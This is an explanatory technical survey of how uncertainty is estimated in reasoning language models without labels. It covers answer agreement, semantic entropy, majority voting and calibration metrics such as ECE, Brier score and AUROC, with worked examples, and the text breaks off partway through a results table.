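# Uncertainty estimation in reasoning language models without difficulty labels

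## What is estimated, and what counts as having no labels

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. A reasoning language model writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives a final answer. Uncertainty estimation means scoring each answer by how far a user should rely on it. The obvious method is to collect questions with known answers, see where the model fails, and fit a rule to the failures. But known answers cost money, and nobody has them for many of the questions people ask these models.

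Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and compare the answers, and perhaps the working too. Researchers disagree about what it means when ten runs produce seven different answers rather than one. The difference might reflect how hard the question is for the model, whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or only a strong tendency to give a particular answer. Some of this disagreement is about terms, because papers use "difficulty" for at least three quantities and "without labels" for several different setups.

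### How a model produces a trace and an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Software called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

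A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The software developer Armin Ronacher explains that training teaches the model to write its thinking into a scratchpad, as plain text, before it answers. In gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with open weights (anyone can download its parameters), the analysis and the final answer are the same kind of text, and a different marker opens each. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

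Outsiders often cannot read a model's reasoning trace. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens its hosted models used but withholds the text. Developers who run gpt-oss themselves get the raw trace and must decide what to do with it, which OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* discusses. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that developers cannot switch off the model's thinking and that the thinking text is returned empty by default. Methods that use traces are therefore mostly limited to open-weight models, while methods that compare final answers work on nearly any model.

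### Why repeated runs differ

The decoder can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or it can draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. Temperature is the setting that controls how much the draw favours the leading tokens. If token *i* has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate how temperature changes the probabilities of four possible next tokens in a customer-service program. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the highest-scoring token has probability 0.637 and the lowest-scoring has 0.019. At temperature 0.5 these probabilities are 0.869 and 0.001, and at temperature 2 they are 0.453 and 0.079. The model's scores are the same at all three temperatures. As the temperature approaches zero,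 sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Each token in a trace depends on the tokens before it, so two runs that diverge at the second sentence may try different methods and reach different answers. This can happen even with greedy decoding. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can change with the type and number of processors and with how many requests they handle together. In one of their examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the texts differed from that word on. Longer traces have more points at which this can happen, so the spread across runs mixes the model's uncertainty with arithmetic noise.

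Disagreement among answers therefore depends on the temperature setting as well as the model. A low enough temperature will make almost any model appear certain. Experimenters usually use the temperature that the developer recommends, which differs between models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ran gpt-oss-20b at 1.0 and two other models at 0.6. Users of commercial models may be unable to choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that setting it in a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

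### Majority answer and answer agreement

A sample is one complete run, with a trace and a final answer. Given K samples on a question, the majority answer is the one that appears most often, and answer agreement is the share of the K samples that give it. Del and colleagues break ties at random. Papers often call this share self-consistency. If five runs return 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, the majority answer is 12 and the agreement is 0.6. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so the score is coarse when K is small.

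Measuring agreement between answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter and easy to compare. For free text, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) treats two answers as the same if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. A judge overstates disagreement if it is too strict and understates it if it is too lax.

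### Three meanings of difficulty

A difficulty label is a rating, from a source outside the model, of how hard a problem is. For example, when a teacher marks an algebra problem as hard, the label describes how pupils do on it, which may or may not match how a language model does.

Difficulty for the model is a separate quantity, usually measured by the success rate, which is the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that are correct. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, use this rate to guide training. They have the model attempt a question several times, mark each attempt 1 or 0 against the known answer, and define the question's difficulty as one minus the average mark. Calculating difficulty this way requires a known answer, and the result applies only to one model at one stage of its training. The estimate is also noisy. If a model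 solves a question 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, eight attempts will contain no correct answer in about two cases out of three, and the question will look impossible.

Researchers also use "difficulty" to mean disagreement, which is one minus the answer agreement. They use this measure because they can compute it without correct answers or human ratings.

For a question with exactly one right answer, agreement limits what the success rate can be. If the majority answer is right, the success rate equals the agreement. If it is wrong, every correct sample is in the minority, so the success rate is at most one minus the agreement. An agreement of 0.6 is therefore consistent with a success rate of 0.6 or anything from 0 to 0.4, and an agreement of 1 is consistent with a success rate of 1 or 0. High agreement means the success rate is either high or low, but doesn't show which.

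### Difficulty, ignorance, ambiguity and plain error

Difficulty, in the ordinary sense, is only one of several causes of a bad answer. The model has what it needs but reaches the right answer unreliably. For example, it might drop a term in one out of three long calculations. Another cause is ignorance, where the model lacks a fact. If the birth date of a minor official never appeared in the training data, reasoning cannot recover it. The model may still guess, and its guesses may vary or may be the same plausible date every time. A question can also be ambiguous, with two readings and a sound answer to each. In plain error, the model has a settled wrong answer and gives it as readily as it would a right one.

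These four problems need different remedies. More attempts may help with a long calculation. If a fact is missing, the model should search for it or admit that it does not have it, and if a question is ambiguous, the model should ask the user to clarify. A settled error needs outside correction because the model's behaviour may show no sign of it. A user who saw only a score that merged all four would know that something might be wrong, but not what to do about it.

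The four questions in the table are invented, as are the ten sampled answers to each.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Answer agreement | Right answer | Success rate | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet is the largest in the solar system? | Jupiter 10 | 1.0 | Jupiter | 1.0 | Known fact |
| Which planet in the solar system has the hottest surface? | Mercury 10 | 1.0 | Venus | 0 | Misconception |
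| What is the capital of Georgia? | Tbilisi 6, Atlanta 4 | 0.6 | Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state | 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the reading | Ambiguous question |
| How many prime numbers lie between 1,000 and 1,100? | 16 in six runs, 15 in four | 0.6 | 16 | 0.6 | Hard question |

The two planet questions have the same agreement score, and only someone who already has the right answers can tell them apart. The Georgia and primes questions also share a score, 0.6. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, lists as a strength of agreement its ability to pick up several plausible answers where scores built from token probabilities may miss them. The Georgia row is an example. But a user can't tell from the 0.6 whether to ask what was meant or to run the count again.

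The traces might do better with that pair. A trace about Georgia could include both the country and the state as possible meanings, while a trace about the primes could contain a number wrongly struck off a list. It is less clear whether traces would help with the planets. A run that ends in Mercury may mention the thick atmosphere of Venus, or it may go straight to the wrong planet, just as another run goes straight to Jupiter.

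### What "label-free" covers

A correctness label records whether an answer is right. A method is label-free if it computes its scores without correctness or difficulty labels. Answer agreement and verbalized confidence, the number a model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence, are both label-free. Del and colleagues study both, along with the equal-weight average of the two.

A method can involve training and still count as having no labels. Zollo and colleagues have a model answer each practice question twice and record whether the two answers match. They then train a small predictor to forecast a match from one response alone, without using any information about which answers are correct.

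Other methods train on correctness labels. Researchers show a predictor, or the model itself, many answers marked right or wrong and adjust it until its scores fit the marks. They can also leave the model alone and use the labels only to rescale its scores. If answers with a score of 0.9 turn out right 70% of the time, they map 0.9 to 0.7. A common tool for this is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, so it cannot lift a right answer above a wrong one that started with a higher score. Isotonic regression is normally fitted to correctness labels, but Zollo and colleagues fit it to their records of matching answers, which keeps their method label-free.

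A method that learned from teachers' difficulty ratings, or that set a separate threshold for each level of a mathematics contest, would use difficulty labels. It would not be label-free, even if it never used a correctness label. Zhou and colleagues' "difficulty" is not a label of this kind, because they compute it from correct and incorrect attempts.

Uncertainty estimation can also depend on labels indirectly. Del and colleagues point out that part of reasoning models' training rewards answers a program can verify, chiefly in mathematics. Correctness labels have therefore shaped the models before any uncertainty method is applied, so "label-free" describes only the method. Choosing settings can also involve labels. A researcher who tries five temperatures and keeps the one whose scores best predict correctness has used labels, even if the formula contains none. Zollo and colleagues guard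 against this by fixing every setting in advance for all 36 of their model-dataset pairings. A user who wants to keep errors under 5% by accepting only answers above some agreement level also needs some labeled answers to find that level.

### Why the test still needs labels

Testing whether a label-free score works requires labels. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) prints its grading prompt, which instructs a language model to judge whether an answer is correct, given the question and the known right answer. The answer may be worded differently from the known one, and may be more or less specific. Grading happens after the model has answered, but every claim about how well a score predicts correctness depends on it.

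Zollo and colleagues give the reason in an inequality. Take all the answers that received a certain confidence. Then

gap between confidence and accuracy ≤ gap between confidence and agreement + gap between agreement and accuracy,

where agreement means the chance that a fresh run reaches an equivalent answer. Repeated runs are enough to estimate the gap between confidence and agreement. The gap between agreement and accuracy involves the right answers, and no quantity of extra sampling will reveal it. Suppose a method reports 0.8 for a batch of answers and fresh runs do match them 80% of the time. If only 55% of the answers are right, the confidence is too high by 0.25, and the runs alone give no hint of it. A method may thus need no labels on the day someone uses it and still owe its credibility to labels that other people collected, on questions that may or may not resemble the user's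 own.

### Four views

The argument for using agreement is that a model able to solve a problem tends to reach the same answer by many routes, while its mistakes vary. The argument for using the trace is that a reasoning model tries and discards candidate answers as it writes, so one trace may already contain uncertainty that an ordinary model would show only across several runs, as Del and colleagues suggest. An objection to both is that agreement measures only how concentrated a model's answers are, so a wrong answer repeated consistently scores as well as a right one. Another objection is that a score can predict correctness without any self-knowledge, because an outside observer of the question might predict the model's failures equally well.

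## How calibration and discrimination are measured

Researchers evaluate a model's confidence scores by comparing them with whether its answers are correct. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that, for example, answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. They discriminate if correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones. Scores can have one property without the other, so two teams can disagree about how good the same model's confidence is if they measure different properties.

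### The definition of calibration

The definition comes from work on classifiers, which are programs that assign a probability to each of several possible answers. For one question, let k be the answer with the highest probability and cₖ that probability. Let yₖ be 1 if answer k is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the standard definition, which Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, adopt, the classifier is perfectly confidence-calibrated if

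E[yₖ − cₖ | cₖ] = 0

at every level of confidence. Among all the questions where the top answer has probability 0.7, that answer is right 70% of the time.

This kind of calibration is a property of a set of questions, so it doesn't help a user find which 30% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are wrong. It also considers only the probability of the top answer. Full calibration is stricter and covers the probabilities of all possible answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues point out that it is infeasible to estimate when there are many of them.

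### Turning sampled text into a classifier

A language model produces text, not a list of answers with probabilities. To treat the model as a classifier, Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, reduce each response to a short answer and group the answers that mean the same thing. Their measure of confidence is the answer agreement, which is the largest group's share of the responses. They then record a 1 if that group's answer matches the known correct answer and a 0 if it doesn't. If 35 responses name Paris as the capital of France, 10 name Rome and 5 name Berlin, the confidence is 0.7 and the record is 1.

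To group answers to most mathematics problems, the researchers extract the final answer with a pattern search and standardize its formatting. For trivia, a second language model shortens each answer ("Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle") and then judges whether two answers agree. A model can be calibrated under one grouping and not under another. Suppose ten samples date a treaty to various years between 1911 and 1919, with the most common year appearing three times. Agreement is 0.3 if the answers are grouped by year and 1.0 if they are grouped by decade, and the decade is also easier to get right.

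### Four measures on ten questions

In a hypothetical test of ten questions, a model answers five with confidence 0.9 and gets four of them right. It answers the other five with confidence 0.5 and gets two right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's accuracy and its mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|.

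Here the bins are the two groups of five, so ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.10.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, a wrong one at 0.9 has 0.81, and any answer at 0.5 has 0.25. Four right answers and one wrong answer at 0.9, plus five answers at 0.5, total 0.04 + 0.81 + 1.25 = 2.10. Dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.21.

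AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, AUROC is (12 + 10/2) / 24, or about 0.71. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

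A risk-coverage curve describes what happens when a system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold τ. In the notation of *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), N_τ is the number of answers that pass. Then

coverage = N_τ / N, and selective risk = (wrong answers that pass) / N_τ.

At a threshold of 0.9, coverage is 0.5 and the risk is 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 lets every answer pass and raises the risk to 0.4. Moving the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve means better overall performance.

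This score can be compared with two others for the same ten answers. The first is a constant 0.6, the model's overall accuracy. The second is the original score with 0.9 lowered to 0.8 and 0.5 lowered to 0.4.

| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Risk at half coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 on average, choosing at random |
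| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, yields a perfect ECE but doesn't help in choosing which answers to trust. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ECE and AUROC together for this reason. Confidence can also rank answers perfectly but be poorly calibrated. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, imagine a model that is right 70% of the time, with confidence 0.6 on every right answer and 0.5 on every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43.

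The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, so it is harder to interpret. The first score's 0.21 is the sum of 0.01 from miscalibration (the squared gap of 0.1 in each bin) and 0.20 from the mixture of right and wrong answers within the bins. The constant's 0.24 comes entirely from this mixture. For this reason, *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses the Brier score as its main measure but does not treat it as a pure measure of calibration.

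ECE is also biased and depends on the choice of bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Suppose the score in the ten-question example were perfectly calibrated, so that answers at 0.9 were right nine times in ten and answers at 0.5 half the time. The accuracy in each group of five would still differ from those rates by chance. ECE counts every difference as a positive gap, so it would average about 0.15, and the 0.10 in the example is no evidence of miscalibration. Larger tests shrink this bias. Nakkiran and colleagues also replace hard bins with SmoothECE, which blends answers of similar confidence.

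The area under the risk-coverage curve has a different weakness. If the most confident answer out of 100 is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and is still 50% after two answers, so one error raises the whole left side of the curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives an example in which the area improves although both AUROC and accuracy get worse. It proposes measuring accepted errors as a share of all questions, so the risk after that first error would be 1% instead of 100%.

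### Agreement looks too high when samples are few

Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability. With unlimited samples, agreement would be 0.5. Two samples match half the time, for an agreement of 1, and differ half the time, for an agreement of 0.5, so the average is 0.75. For any even number of samples K, the expected agreement is

1/2 + C(K, K/2) / 2^(K+1),

where C(K, K/2) is the number of ways to choose half the samples. That comes to about 0.64 with eight samples and 0.56 with fifty. The excess arises because the same samples both select the largest group and measure it, so whatever luck made a group the largest also inflates its share.

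With two samples, the bias is larger when the model is less certain. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the expected agreement is 0.91, close to the true 0.9. If it gives two answers with equal probability, the expected agreement is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so a real difference of 0.4 between the two questions shrinks to 0.16. If one of the two equally likely answers is correct, the majority answer is right half the time, and the model looks overconfident by 0.25 only because the experimenter drew just two samples. Agreement scores from two samples and from fifty are therefore not comparable. Zollo and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing one response with a single fresh run. When two answers are equally likely, the response and the fresh run match half the time, as they should.

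Entropy estimated from a few samples has the opposite bias, with the same effect, because it is too low on average. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures their spread as −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, but an estimate from two samples is 0 bits half the time and 1 bit otherwise, for an average of 0.5. *SENECA* (2026) attributes the shortfall to answers that the sample missed. One correction uses the Good–Turing estimate, which takes the fraction of samples whose group appeared only once as the chance that the next sample brings a new answer. If ten samples fall into groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, that chance is 3/10. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) builds on this estimate to correct both the number of groups and the entropy, without correctness labels.

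### Which answer the score is about

A confidence score must refer to a particular answer, usually the majority answer or a single sampled answer. The same data can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which of the two is used.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that when models without post-training reasoned before answering grade-school mathematics questions, the most common answer was almost always right but won by only a weak plurality. Suppose that answer is always right and takes 70% of the samples on every question, so the model's confidence is 70%. The model is underconfident by 0.3 if accuracy is measured on the majority answer, which is right 100% of the time, but perfectly calibrated if accuracy is measured on single samples, 70% of which are right.

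Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well agreement among samples tracks two targets: whether the majority answer is right, and the share of samples that are right. Fifty-three people on a graduate course each put their assigned questions 50 times to OpenAI models of the gpt-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and each target, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. For the smallest model on GPQA, agreement had a correlation of 0.21 with whether the majority answer was right and 0.12 with the share of right samples, and the 95% interval for the second figure included zero. For a larger model working step by step, the correlation was higher with the share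 of right samples, at 0.54 compared with 0.38. Ding treats the majority answer as the main target because systems that vote return that answer.

That target changes as more samples are drawn. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that on any one question the majority answer converges to the model's most probable answer, so its accuracy approaches 1 or 0. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, its single-sample success rate stays at 40%, but the majority answer is right 35% of the time with three samples and almost never with thousands. A study that raises K from 2 to 50 therefore changes the labels as well as the scores, and an improvement in calibration could come from either.

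The reported confidence should be for the answer the user sees. If a program samples ten responses and displays the first, the confidence should be the share of samples that match the displayed response, which may be well below the majority answer's share.

### Which questions the result covers

Calibration is averaged over a set of questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the result depends on which set is used. For example, when a model reports a confidence of 0.8, it might be right on 95% of arithmetic questions and 65% of history questions. On an equal mix of the two, it is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. But a historian who relies on that result will find that about 35% of the answers are wrong, rather than the 20% that a confidence of 0.8 implies.

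Devic and colleagues found a similar shift in the calibration of stated confidence from Skywork-OR1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its ECE was 0.15 on one set of trivia questions and 0.33 on another. They attributed the difference entirely to the model's differing accuracy on the two sets. Discrimination also depends on the questions, since mixing easy and hard datasets can change AUROC even when the confidence scores stay the same.

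The same concern applies to error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n,

where x is a question's success rate and σ² is the variance of a single answer's mark on that question. More samples per question shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance by a third, and no number of further answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

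Treating repeated answers as independent hides this limit. With the same spread of success rates and 100 answers to each of 60 questions, the correct standard error of the accuracy is about 0.038. Pooling the 6,000 answers as if they came from 6,000 questions gives 0.006, about a sixth of the correct value. In real data, Miller found a threefold understatement for a reading test in which many questions share a passage.

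AUROC has no such simple formula, so researchers usually use the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset from the old one at random, with replacement, recompute the measure, and repeat thousands of times to see how much it varies. They should draw whole questions, each with all its answers. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such comparisons, has this built in. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) resamples 1,750 multiple-choice questions 20,000 times and applies each draw to every method it compares. Ding resamples the participants and their questions, then checks the correlations again by resampling questions alone.

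Del and colleagues instead collect ten samples per question and repeatedly draw K of the ten, keeping every question. Their intervals show how much AUROC would vary if the same model answered the same questions again. The intervals exclude variation from the choice of questions, which matters most for the 60 AIME problems in their study. They also narrow automatically as K approaches ten, because the draws overlap more. Two draws of eight must share at least six samples, and at K = 10 the interval would have zero width.

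Small tests cause problems even with the right bootstrap. If a model gets 57 of 60 questions right, about one resample in twenty will contain no wrong answers, which leaves AUROC undefined. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal-approximation intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and competition sets rarely have that many.

### Ranking or probability

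Researchers disagree about which measure should come first. Devic and colleagues and Del and colleagues both choose AUROC, mainly because many confidence signals have no natural scale. For example, a trace length of 9,000 tokens is not a probability, and an experimenter could record "very likely" as 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, which would change the ECE even though the model's output stayed the same. When Skywork-OR1 could state its confidence as any whole number from 0 to 100, it gave only multiples of five, with 85 and 95 especially common. Agreement lies between 0 and 1, but Del and colleagues object that its precision is coarse and depends on K. Some researchers compute ECE for such scores anyway, and *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) defends this by arguing that the formula needs only a number between 0 and 1.

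AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, but it can change ECE completely. Devic and colleagues observe that isotonic regression will reduce ECE to zero for any score, good or bad, while barely affecting AUROC. ECE is exactly zero only on the answers used for the fit, and AUROC can change slightly because the fit may turn different scores into ties. The choice of measure can also determine which model looks better. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Devic and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a reasoning model trained from it. Accuracy and Brier scores were similar, but the ordinary model had the better ECE and the reasoning model had the better AUROC.

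Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable than calibration and less useful once a system is in use, because someone who acts on a confidence of 0.9 needs such answers to be correct 90% of the time. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.

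Suppose a right answer to any of the ten questions scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 3/4. A user who trusts the first score answers the five questions at 0.9 and ends with 4 − 3 = 1 point. A user with the constant 0.6 never answers and scores 0, so discrimination is worth one point here. Now suppose a wrong answer loses 5 points, which raises the break-even chance to 5/6. The first user still answers the five questions at 0.9, although their true accuracy is 0.8, and ends with 4 − 5 = −1, while the user with the constant still scores 0. The first score's AUROC is 0.71 under both penalties, so it does not show that relying on this score has become worse than using the constant.

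AUROC is the better test of whether a label-free signal carries any information about correctness, because recalibration can fix a poor scale but cannot add missing information. Recalibration requires correctness labels, however. Without them, a high AUROC supports answering the questions with the highest confidence first but gives no basis for deciding where to stop. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) would judge confidence signals by the decisions they improve, because a signal can rank answers better than chance and still never change which answer a system gives.

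## The case for agreement among sampled answers

When a question has a single solution, correct answers always agree, so agreement among a model's sampled answers is evidence of correctness if its wrong answers tend to differ. If the model's errors are spread over many possible answers, two runs will rarely make the same mistake, so matching answers are probably right.

### The assumption that errors scatter

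Take a question with exactly one right answer. Let q be the success rate, and let c be the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers sampled for the same question are identical. Two independent runs agree if both are right, which has probability q², or if both make the same mistake, which has probability (1 − q)²c. When they agree, the chance that their shared answer is right is therefore

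q² / (q² + (1 − q)²c).

With a success rate q of 0.3 and a collision index c of 0.05, a match between two sampled answers raises the chance that they are right from 0.3 to 0.79. If every wrong answer is the same, c is 1 and a match lowers that chance to 0.16. In general, a match raises the chance whenever c is less than q / (1 − q).

A real test mixes questions of different kinds. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 55%. With a collision index of 0.1, the model's first answer is right 93% of the time when a second run gives the same answer, and 23% of the time when it gives a different one. With a collision index of 1, these figures are 57% and 50%, so agreement barely helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, even though the model's accuracy is unchanged.

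The number of possible answers limits how widely errors can scatter. On a yes-or-no question, the collision index is always 1. With four options it is at least 1/3, a minimum reached only when the model's errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options. The index can be much lower when the answer could be any whole number below 1,000.

The case for expecting wrong answers to scatter is strongest in mathematics. A correct solution by algebra and a correct solution by geometry must reach the same number, but a dropped sign in one run and a missed case in another will usually lead to different numbers. Answers can also scatter when a model lacks a fact, because nothing makes its guesses agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the function of STARD10, a protein that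 transfers lipids. Different runs of LLaMA 2 Chat, an open-weight model, said that it regulates the mTOR pathway, the cell's skeleton, the recombination of chromosomes or the breakdown of fats. However, the argument does not rule out a model making the same wrong guess in many runs.

### Majority voting

In 2022, Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a method called self-consistency, in which the user samples several reasoning traces and returns the majority answer. In *Certified Self-Consistency*, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) trace the logic to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority verdict becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

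When a question has more than two possible answers, a large enough vote will find the right one as long as it is more probable than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers gives each wrong answer only 7%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) analyses the case with two options, where all errors fall on the same wrong answer. If the model answers a question correctly with probability q, a majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. This raises a success rate of 0.7 to 0.78 but lowers any success rate that is already below one half.

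If all the questions in the mixed set above were yes-or-no questions, a majority vote over three answers would lower accuracy from 55% to 54%. Liu proves a condition that rules out such losses, which experimenters can test by sampling two answers to each question and checking them. Three votes are sure to beat one if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The mixed set doesn't meet this condition, because the shares are 25% and 32.5%.

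Agreement works as a confidence score to the extent that wrong majority answers receive smaller shares of the vote than right ones. Voting itself depends on a different condition, that the right answer is the most probable one. If that were always true, a large vote would always succeed and no score would be needed.

### Semantic entropy

Free-text answers need a further step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed a three-step method that groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

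1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. A small language model trained on entailment reads the question with one answer, then the question with the other, and judges whether the second follows from the first. It then repeats the test in the opposite direction. The question has to be included because the bare word "Paris" entails nothing.
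3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the totals, −Σ p log p.

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94, using natural logarithms. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", there would be nothing to group and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

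Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "He was born in Lyon in 1911" entails "He was born in Lyon", but the second does not entail the first, so they go in separate groups. This strictness can lead the method to overstate uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service that the model answered with "1998" in some runs and "1 October 1998" in others. The method separated these answers and flagged the model as uncertain, although none of the answers contradicted another.

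Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that the entailment model correctly judged whether answers had the same meaning 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* later compared groupings based on entailment with a person's groupings. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.89 on measures where 1 means identical groupings, so the groups used to compute the entropy are uncertain.

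Errors also scattered on average in the *Semantic Uncertainty* experiments, though much less when the model had a passage to constrain its answers. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ten answers contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, where the model reads a passage first, the figures were 1.77 and 1.27. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, and counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66.

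Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. A classifier trained on correctness labels reached 0.687, and it did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Farquhar and colleagues also introduced a version that replaces probabilities with each group's share of the samples, which performed about as well. That version suits reasoning models, because computing the exact probability of a final answer would require summing over every trace that could lead to it.

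They aim to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, because such errors may repeat on every run. Their AUROC still counts all errors, and they infer from the good result that confabulations make up a large part of them. That inference is reasonable for the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models they tested. None of those was a reasoning model, however, and the inference would be weaker for a model whose training removed arbitrary errors faster than repeated ones.

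### Agreement in reasoning models

Del and colleagues tested three reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. They compared agreement, verbalized confidence and the average of the two. When they used several samples, they took the verbalized confidence only from the runs that gave the majority answer. The table shows the average AUROC in each domain.

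| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities, law and business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
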